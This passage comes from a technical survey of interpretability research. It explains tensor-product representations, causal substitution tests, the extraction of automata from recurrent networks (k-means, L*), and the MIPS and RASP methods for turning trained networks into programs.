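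McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, add a linear map W and an offset b, which turn the summed table into a vector of the same size as the network's hidden state:

h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

For example, two-letter lists can be encoded with the fillers A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives (3, 1) for CA and (1, 3) for AC. If W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) and b is (1, -1), the hidden states are (8, 0) and (6, 2). The letters are no longer obvious from these numbers, but subtracting b and then applying the inverse of W recovers them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that the fillers can be recovered exactly from the summed tables if the role vectors are linearly independent, and uses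 the same formula to explain several other interpretability methods.

The formula also forces certain hidden states to be related. Write [Q, 1] for W(f ⊗ r), where f is the vector for Q and r is the vector for first place. Then

QMZ = [Q, 1] + [M, 2] + [Z, 3] + b

QS = [Q, 1] + [S, 2] + b

VS = [V, 1] + [S, 2] + b

QMZ - QS + VS = [V, 1] + [M, 2] + [Z, 3] + b = VMZ

This equality depends on counting positions from the left. Counting from the right, Q is third from the end in QMZ but second from the end in QS, so the two terms for Q do not cancel. Lists of equal length must still satisfy similar equalities, such as QM - QS + VS = VM.

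### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. An earlier version appeared in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), which applied it to recurrent networks. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in which an encoder turns a list of letters into a hidden state and a decoder produces the output from that state.
2. Choose the fillers (here, the letters) and a set of roles.
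3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. Feed the formula's vectors for new lists to the network's own decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

McCoy and colleagues compared five sets of roles on lists of up to six letters:

| Roles | Role of M in QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
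| Right-to-left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second from the start and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

The networks copied a list, reversed it, or took letters alternately from its start and end. These three tasks and four architectures made twelve settings, with ten networks in each. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven settings and 97.3% in the other, a transformer that reversed lists and whose decoder could see only one vector. Bag-of-words roles failed in all twelve settings but did reasonably well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter.

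The formula could have failed, because with bidirectional roles it must build a hidden state for each of about 321 million possible lists from only 26 × 21 = 546 letter-role pairs. Extra parameters don't explain its success, because neighbour roles are far more numerous than bidirectional ones but always did worse. The test is weakest for the ordinary transformers, which have a separate vector for each letter and so may not need to combine several letters in one vector.

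### Sentences in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied the vectors that seven open language models compute for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence. They trained a separate network, the reader, to reconstruct the preceding words from this vector, then gave it the formula's vectors instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reader always reconstructed the words correctly from either the model's vector or the formula's. For lists and more varied sentences, formulas with bidirectional roles worked best.

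On varied sentences, the reader was often more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula's contain a clean one. This is plausible, since the reader was trained only on the noisy vectors. But the formula computes its vectors from the correct words, so it can also restore details that are blurred in the model's. The reader was also a new network, so these results do not show that the language models themselves use the structure.

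### Six tasks in one language model

To test that, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for the part of the prompt that varied with vectors computed from the formula, at every layer, and let the model write its answer. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logical deduction, running short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences.

The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". They were also based on the assumption that each word's vector contains that word and all the words before it. With these roles, the model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. The gap was largest in arithmetic.

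This score counts correct answers, not agreement with the original model. GPT-OSS-20b solved 76% of the logical deduction problems. Two systems with that accuracy could both be right on as few as 52% of them, so similar scores don't prove that the formula reproduces the model's mistakes.

The description is also less compact than the equation looks. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula separately at each of 25 layers, and W alone has 14.4 million entries per layer. The program task needed 3,771 roles. The researchers' own parsing procedure assigned these roles, so the formula does not explain how the model computes them.

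### Editing one part of a hidden state

Since the formula is a sum, an experimenter can change one part of the network's real hidden state by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another:

h_new = h - W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

In GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues made such edits at every word whose vector should contain the changed pair. Replacing 3 with 8 in "-2 + 3 * -4" should change the answer from -14 to -34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a role, for example to make "polite" describe the subject of a sentence instead of the object. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

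Edits to roles might only change a word's place in the sequence. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth, but the adjective moves to the object of the verb in the first sentence and away from the object in the second. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence they were designed for. When McCoy and colleagues swapped the edits within a pair, the success rate was usually below 10%, though it reached 61% in one case with relative clauses. The model's vectors therefore encode grammatical position, probably mixed with linear position.

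### New combinations of fillers and roles

A good fit does not prove that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. The network could have an unrelated vector for every pair, even for "Q in first place" and "Q in second place". The equality for QMZ would still hold, because it requires only that the hidden state be a sum over pairs. McCoy and colleagues built a network with random pair vectors, and the formula fitted it well.

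They therefore fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. If a network has an unrelated vector for each pair, the missing vectors can't be inferred from the others. The formula failed this test on the network with random pair vectors and passed it on one built from real tensor products. It also did much better than chance on most trained networks, including all seven language models. The exceptions were one type of transformer trained on letters and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic.

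The result depends on how McCoy and colleagues fit the formula. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can assign an unrelated vector to each pair. It had enough in the list experiments, with 300 dimensions for 300 nouns. They therefore added a penalty that discourages the use of extra dimensions. In three language models, accuracy on examples with five new pairs was zero without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The systematic solution fits these models well, but fitting without the penalty does not find it.

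A systematic code also does not guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role. They suggest that training may organise the vectors only for the combinations of words and roles that appear in the training data.

### A counter inside a recurrent network

The formula describes what a hidden state contains, but a program also specifies how its variables change. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks that count have a variable that works like a program's counter. Each network read 1 to 20 items and then a trigger symbol, and had to produce one response per item followed by an end symbol. The items and responses were different symbols in one version of the task and the same in another.

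Grant and colleagues compared two programs. The up-down program has one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The up-up program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

To find a variable, they used distributed alignment search. This method trains a rotation Q of the hidden space so that one block of the rotated coordinates carries the variable. The experimenter then copies that block from a source run into a target run:

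h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 - D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

where D selects the block. For example, suppose a network has two units, with the count along (0.6, 0.8) and the phase, -1 or 1, along (-0.8, 0.6). A target with count 2 and phase 1 is at (0.4, 2.2), and a source with count 5 and phase -1 is at (3.8, 3.4). Copying only the count gives (2.2, 4.6), and the network should now produce five more responses. Both units change, so copying either one alone would not work. In an LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues copied the two units that most visibly followed the count, and the network behaved as predicted only 39.9% of the time.

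The table shows how often the output matched each program after a swap, for LSTMs and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The last two columns show the results when any invertible linear map is allowed instead of only a rotation.

| Network and symbols | Up-down count, rotation | Up-up item count, rotation | Up-down count, linear map | Up-up item count, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
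| GRU, different | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| LSTM, different | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| GRU, same | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, same | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

With different symbols and rotations, the up-down program clearly fits better. In GRUs with a single symbol, neither program fits. In one such GRU, the hidden state moved along a line while the network read the items, then jumped back and moved the same way during the responses, at a speed that depended on the total.

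With general linear maps, both programs fit almost every network, so a good fit does not identify which program a network runs. Unlike a rotation, a linear map does not require the variables to have perpendicular directions, so it can compute one variable from others. For example, it can compute the up-down count by subtracting the response count from the item count. The maps did not fit every program, since a third program reached only 72% and 89% in the two types of GRU.

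The counter is not exact even where the up-down program fits best. In GRUs with different symbols, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, whereas a program's variable can change from 2 to 17 as easily as from 2 to 3. Grant and colleagues call the networks' inexact variables graded. The failures may come partly from the method, because the data used to train both the networks and the rotations contained fewer large counts.

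Two-layer transformers solved the task by recomputing the total at every step, with each item contributing +1 and each response -1, rather than keeping a running count. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's latest first-layer hidden state with one from another sequence, the output still followed the original sequence about 96% of the time. With different symbols, swapping one of the +1 or -1 contributions worked 80% to 88% of the time, while swapping a running count worked 11% to 13% of the time. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer can update a running state only once per attention layer, so two layers can't carry a count through 20 items.

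### What a successful substitution proves

Sutter and colleagues found that a complicated enough map can align any network with any algorithm, and the results with linear maps are a mild case of this problem. Accuracy after a swap should therefore be judged against how complicated the map is. In the Pythia language models, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the required map can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one even when their accuracy is the same.

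Swaps can also create hidden states that never occur in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the new state could activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, which might produce the predicted answer by a different mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, an added penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy.

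Replacing whole vectors with McCoy and colleagues' formula should carry less of this risk, because they fit the formula to real hidden states. The formula's main weakness is that it may make distinctions the network does not. Bidirectional roles are equivalent to left-to-right ones if "second of three" and "second of four" have the same vector, so they would also succeed on a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that finding the network's actual roles would require removing parts of the formula until accuracy fell. They did not try this, because they wanted to know whether any such formula works.

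These experiments are therefore good evidence that the networks combine information about elements and positions in a roughly additive way, and that later computation depends on this structure. They are weaker evidence for a particular set of roles, which the experimenter has to propose. They also don't distinguish the tensor product from other ways of binding symbols in vectors, many of which are special cases of the same formula.

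### Compositional structure and discrete structure

A code is compositional if it builds the vector for a whole from the vectors for its parts by a fixed rule. A compositional code need not be discrete. In the two-letter example, changing C from 3 to 2.01 leaves the formula exactly true but puts C very close to B. A filler could vary continuously, like the hue of an object, and the hidden states would then fill a continuous curve or surface. A code can also be discrete without being compositional. Examples are the two clusters of a parity network, which have no parts, and a table that assigns an unrelated vector to every list.

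The letter networks have finitely many hidden states because there are finitely many lists. The fitted filler vectors can take any real values, and accuracy after substitution doesn't measure how far apart the vectors are. In language models, the circles for the digits of a number might have both properties, if digits are the fillers and their places are the roles.

The formula resembles that of an integer lattice. Let k be a vector with one entry for each filler-role pair, equal to 1 if the pair is present and 0 if not. The hidden state is then h = Ak + b, where the columns of A are the pair vectors. But with bidirectional roles, the letter networks have 546 pairs and only 64 dimensions, so the columns cannot be linearly independent. The equation alone therefore does not guarantee a regular grid.

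The counting networks provide more direct evidence of regular spacing. In the LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the single direction that best carried the count. The states moved in roughly equal steps, one for each item, and then back again during the responses. Swaps along this direction worked 82.6% of the time. A network that simply added a constant amount as each item arrived, like the linear networks discussed earlier, would produce equal steps without having to pull its hidden state back to the nearest whole number.

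## Extracting automata and programs from trained networks

Extraction methods derive an automaton or a program from the trained network, whereas a substitution test requires the researcher to propose the formula. Most studies check whether the extracted machine solves the network's training task, which is easier than testing whether it matches the network exactly. The two standards can conflict, because an exact description of a flawed network has to reproduce its mistakes.

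### Clusters as states

The usual alternative to merging a tree of prefixes is to cluster the hidden states, treat each cluster as a state of the automaton, record which cluster follows which on each symbol, and minimise the resulting automaton. An early version by Omlin and Giles split each unit's range into equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes. Even two intervals per unit give 2^50 boxes for a network of 50 units. With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, K.

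In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured how often k-means finds the right automaton for the seven Tomita languages. They trained ten networks per language, each with different random starting activations, and extracted an automaton from each network for every number of clusters from 3 to 15. When the same symbol led from one cluster to several clusters, they kept only the most frequent transition. They counted an automaton as correct only if it classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for language 1, 50% for language 3 and 75% on average.

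Many extractions failed because K was too small. The correct automata extracted for language 3 had six states, so three, four or five clusters could not produce them. Once K was large enough, the starting activations made little difference. Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to Kolen's objection that small differences between hidden states can grow. It answers the objection for networks that have learned a regular language, but not for chaotic ones.

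An extracted automaton can also be more accurate than its network. After ten epochs on language 3, one network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings of length 200. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, presumably because keeping only the most frequent transitions removed errors that build up in the network over many steps. The automaton therefore incorrectly described the network's behavior on 91% of the long strings.

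### Learning an automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, to extract an automaton without fixing the clusters of hidden states in advance. L* needs two kinds of information: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network, with a counterexample if it doesn't.

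The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each entry records whether the network accepts the two joined together, and beginnings with identical rows count as one state. For a parity network, which accepts strings with an odd number of ones, the table can start with the empty string as its only ending. The network rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so there are two states. The row for "0" matches the row for the empty string, the row for "10" matches the row for "1", and the row for "11" matches the row for the empty string. Every transition therefore leads to one of these two states, and the table describes the parity machine. When an automaton has too few states, a counterexample provides a new ending that separates two beginnings with identical rows.

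The Myhill-Nerode theorem explains why this works. A language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if every continuation is accepted after both or after neither (Marzouk, 2020, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*). The smallest automaton for a regular language is unique and has one state per class. L* therefore recovers the language that the network accepts, however the network arranges its hidden states.

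Checking a proposed automaton is harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the check with a coarse partition of the hidden space, which starts as a single region. They run the network and the automaton on the same strings, shortest first. If the two classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If one region contains hidden states that correspond to two different automaton states, there is some ending that the automaton accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. Running the network on that ending from both hidden states shows whether the automaton or the partition is wrong. If the partition is wrong, they use a standard classifier to split the region in two.

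Every counterexample found in this way is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, and each state of the final automaton exists because the network classifies some strings differently. The extracted automaton is therefore never more complicated than the network's language requires. But even when the automaton and the map agree, the network may differ from both.

The method recovered all seven Tomita languages from networks with 100 units per layer, in less than two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages. For 36 of them, the method found exactly the right language within its 30-second limit. Splitting each unit's range in two, as Omlin and Giles had suggested, did not produce a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

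A network can also score perfectly on its test set without learning the intended language. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted the invalid addresses "25.net" and "5x.nem". After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states and was barely more accurate than chance on the training strings, and the extraction ran out of time. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

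No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses, because they can be nested to any depth. L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each new counterexample, up to depth eight. When the counterexamples came from random strings, extraction reached only depth two or three. The method also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

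### From hidden states to a program

An automaton lists states without giving them a meaning, and it cannot represent an unlimited running total. Michaud and colleagues therefore look for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states and turn the network into a short Python program, a method they call MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis).

MIPS starts by searching for a small network that can do the task. The network's update function f and output function g are small ReLU networks, so five numbers describe its size: the number of hidden units, and the width and depth of f and g. At each size, MIPS trains five copies with different random seeds. It increases the size until one copy gets a whole batch of 65,536 test examples right, then searches for a smaller size that also works. For the task of repeating the number from k steps earlier, the search ended with k + 1 hidden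 units, just enough to store that number and every number since.

The next step simplifies the weights. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing every hidden state h with Mh leaves the network's answers unchanged, provided the weights change to match. For a linear update

h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b

the new weights are MWM⁻¹, MV and Mb, and the output function undoes M. MIPS chooses M to put W into Jordan normal form, which has the eigenvalues on the diagonal, some ones just above it and zeros elsewhere. Further steps simplify V and b, and weights within 0.01 of a whole number are then rounded to it.

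These steps can greatly simplify the final program. Without them, the program for the sum of the last five numbers has five variables with updates such as next_a = -b + c + 190. With them, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

But Jordan normal form is sensitive to small errors. The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which makes a network forget after two steps, is already in this form. If training leaves 0.001 in place of the lower-left zero, the eigenvalues become 0.032 and -0.032, and the Jordan form becomes a diagonal matrix of these values, without the 1. MIPS therefore uses a high tolerance, 0.7, for treating eigenvalues as equal.

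### Bits and look-up tables

After simplification, MIPS tries to label each hidden state with bits or whole numbers. In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. MIPS tries every way of assigning the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for four clusters to 40,320 for eight and about 2 × 10^13 for sixteen.

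The labels turn f and g into look-up tables. In binary addition, with the lowest digits first, the next cluster depends only on the sum of the old carry and the two new digits:

| Old carry plus new digits | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS then looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, a formula always exists, because it can list every input combination that gives a 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also tries formulas that use only their sum. Here it finds that the output bit is the XOR of the three inputs and that the new carry is 1 when their sum exceeds 1. This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard method in computer hardware.

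For whole numbers, MIPS fits a linear formula and rounds its coefficients. If the rule is not linear, MIPS searches all expressions of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and ten operations, including addition, absolute value and remainder.

The network for the sum of the last two numbers places its hidden states on a skewed two-dimensional lattice. The extracted program has two variables and the updates

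a_t = x_t - b_{t-1} + 99, b_t = 99 - x_t

with a_t as the output. So b stores the latest number as its distance below 99, and a equals x_{t-1} + x_t, as required. In terms of the last two inputs,

(a, b) = x_{t-1}(1, 0) + x_t(1, -1) + (0, 99)

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, -1) are 45° apart, so even the program's variables form a skewed copy of the pair (x_{t-1}, x_t).

### Finding a lattice

To label hidden states with whole numbers, MIPS has to work out the lattice from points that cover only part of it. In one dimension, it uses Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. In the earlier example of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the other points lie 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0 above the lowest one. Dividing the largest of these distances by the next and keeping the remainder gives

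6.0 = 1 × 4.5 + 1.5

4.5 = 3 × 1.5 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 1.5, which also divides the remaining distance, so the spacing is 1.5. Subtracting one spacing from 1.7 gives the offset, 0.2.

With real hidden states, the remainder is never exactly zero. If the two distances were 6.02 and 4.49, the first remainder would be 1.53 and the second -0.10. Continuing until the remainder was exactly zero would give a spacing of 0.01, which is too fine to be informative. MIPS therefore stops when a remainder falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 gives a sensible spacing of 1.53.

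In two dimensions, the method uses areas instead of distances. Any two vectors between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of the area of the lattice's smallest cell. For example, suppose the vectors are (3, 3), (4, 2) and (2, 0). The first and third span an area of 6, the second and third an area of 4, and the first and second an area of 6. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 2, so the smallest cell has area 2. Euclid's algorithm finds this by subtracting 4 from 6, and subtracting the corresponding vectors, (3, 3) - (4, 2), gives (-1, 1). This vector and (2, 0) span an area of 2, so they generate the whole lattice. In more dimensions, the method uses volumes in the same way. If the network's update is linear, MIPS can skip this procedure and read the lattice vectors directly from the weights.

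Michaud and colleagues don't know the best threshold in advance, so they try many values between 0.001 and 1. They also vary how much of the data they use, because errors accumulate when the algorithm needs many steps. Among the resulting lattices, they choose the one with the shortest description, measured by the total of

log(1 + |k|²) + log(1 + (error / 0.0001)²)

over all the points. For the four points above, a spacing of 0.1 with the same offset gives the labels k = 15, 30, 60 and 75. The first term then adds up to 29.0, compared with 8.4 for a spacing of 1.5.

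### Lattices that fit by chance

A search over many spacings can find a lattice where there is none. If a point counts as a fit when it lies within 10% of the spacing on either side of a lattice position, a random point fits with probability 0.2. If one point sets the offset, four more random points all fit a given spacing with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. Trying about 600 independent spacings would therefore yield about one false lattice on average.

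More points or a stricter tolerance quickly reduce the risk. With nine free points the probability falls to about 5 in ten million, and with four free points and a tolerance of 1% it is about 2 in ten million. But only points in different places count. If 10,000 hidden states fall into four tight clusters along a line, one cluster sets the offset and the other three are free, so the probability is 0.008 with a tolerance of 10%.

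Labels from a false lattice will rarely follow a short formula that gives the right answer on every test example, so finding one later in the pipeline is better evidence of a lattice than the fit alone.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task on which none of their networks reached 100% accuracy, so the other 30 failures are failures of extraction, not of training. The tasks differ widely by type:

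| Type of task | Solved | Examples solved | Examples not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 11 of 20 | Binary addition, parity of the whole string | Binary division by 3, 5 and 7; balanced parentheses |
| Whole numbers, linear rule | 17 of 18 | Sums of the last two to seven numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Whole numbers, other rules | 3 of 12 | Absolute value | Minimum, maximum, most frequent number |
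| Addition in bases 3 to 7 | 0 of 5 | None | All |
| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| Reducing a grey image to black and white | 0 of 1 | None | All |

In the linear tasks, the lattice comes from the whole-number inputs, so success shows that the method can recover a lattice but not that training created one. Most of the bit tasks are more informative because a linear update cannot calculate a carry or a parity bit that stays between 0 and 1.

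Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons why MIPS fails. One is noise combined with nonlinearity. In the network that computes the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states are close to a finite set, but the lattice is bent or blurred enough that a few entries in the look-up table are wrong. A person can still see the rule, but the automatic search rejects any formula that disagrees with the table. The other is that some networks compute with continuous quantities, while MIPS assumes discrete states. This is why it fails on the tasks of finding the most frequent number.

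Limits built into MIPS's search may account for some of its failures. A network that outputs the parity of the last four bits needs at least 16 states, which is too many to try every labelling. Binary division by 3 needs six states, one for each combination of remainder (0, 1 or 2) and output bit, but the bit method expects a power of two. In base-3 addition, the natural formula for the next digit, (carry + c + d) mod 3, takes seven symbols in MIPS's notation, one more than the limit. The length limit can't explain the failures on totals modulo 4 to 8, because their formula is as short as the one for modulo 3. MIPS also failed on a task with only two states, reporting whether the number of symbols so far is odd or even. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks discrete structure.

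Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 of them, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Language models have since become far better at programming, so the comparison is now only of historical interest.

### How exact the programs are

To prove the binary-addition program correct, Michaud and colleagues translated the Python code into Dafny by hand and added statements that must hold after every step, mainly that the carry variable equals the true carry and that all digits computed so far are correct. Dafny checked that each step preserves these statements. The theorem covers pairs of ten-bit numbers, but the same reasoning works for any length.

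There are only 1,048,576 such pairs, so running the original network on all of them would settle whether the program matches the network exactly in this domain. Longer inputs require a proof that the hidden states stay in the right regions at every step, like the interval calculation for the one-unit parity network.

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied recurrent networks that assign probabilities to strings. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton when the network uses ReLU activations and has unlimited precision.

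To prove this, Marzouk and de la Higuera show how to construct, for any computer program, such a network that simulates it one step at a time. While the program runs, the network gives the string of n a's the probability 1/2^(n+1), the same as a certain one-state automaton does. If the program stops, the network's probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it does.

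Limiting the comparison to strings below a given length makes the problem decidable, but the worst cases take exponential time. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered whether the two probabilities differ by more than a given amount on any string up to a given length. This is NP-hard even for networks with limited precision, so probably no fast method works in every case.

The proof of that last result uses a network with two hidden units, whose computation does not depend on which symbols it reads, and an automaton that encodes a logic puzzle in many overlapping paths. The difficulty comes from the automaton, so the proof does not show that comparing a network with a small deterministic automaton is hard. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easy to check.

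### Extraction from transformers

Finite automata are often a poor way to describe transformers. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) mentions work from 2024 that extracted automata from transformers by treating the networks as black boxes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that any encoder-decoder transformer with floating-point numbers and no final softmax has an automaton that matches it bit for bit. But the automaton's state includes every bit of an activation vector, so the automaton is no simpler than the transformer.

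A smaller automaton can still be impractical for nested structures. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with nesting depth, whereas a transformer can process one level after another in successive layers. With two kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep, an automaton needs 2,047 states, one for each possible sequence of open brackets.

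Researchers have therefore turned to programs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a transformer that becomes discrete during training. Each attention head ends up copying one value from one position, and each small feed-forward network normally combines just two values. A search for simple formulas then turns the parts into Python. For the parity of the last two bits, the simplified program is

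y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2 x_t x_{t-1}

which is 1 exactly when the two bits differ.

After rounding, the extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of which came from the MIPS benchmark. Of the other four, MIPS solves only binary addition, on which the programs had an accuracy of 0.99. Their accuracy was 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on division by 3 and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field. The method also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities. Since Zhang and colleagues built discreteness into the architecture, these results are not evidence that ordinary transformers become discrete.

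Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small GPT-2-style transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations resemble a transformer's: choosing positions to attend to, averaging the values found there, and changing the value at each position separately. Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer can be translated exactly into their version of RASP if its normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones. The program's variables refer to symbols and positions instead of hidden units, which makes them easier to read.

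The exact translation follows every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the translated program had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. When Huang and colleagues removed every part that hardly affected the output, both programs shrank to the same three lines, which calculate how often each character has occurred and choose the most frequent.

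They trained the transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a transformer still succeeded at these lengths, and for nine of the 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which no transformer succeeded. Extraction counted as successful if the program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, so the extracted programs may be only approximate. The link between a short program and success on long strings resembles the link between state merger and generalisation in recurrent networks.

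Programs can also be extracted from networks without separate hidden states. One transformer learned to continue strings of nested brackets up to four deep. The program extracted from it calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start. It allows a closing bracket if the opening fraction is larger than the closing fraction, and another opening bracket if the difference between them is less than four times the marker's fraction. After one opening bracket, the three fractions are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. After two opening brackets and a closing one, the depth is again one, but the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The same depth thus corresponds to different values at different points in the string. A single bracket changes the difference between the first two fractions by about 1/2 at the start of a string but by less than 0.007 after 150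 symbols, so the network needs more precision as the string gets longer.
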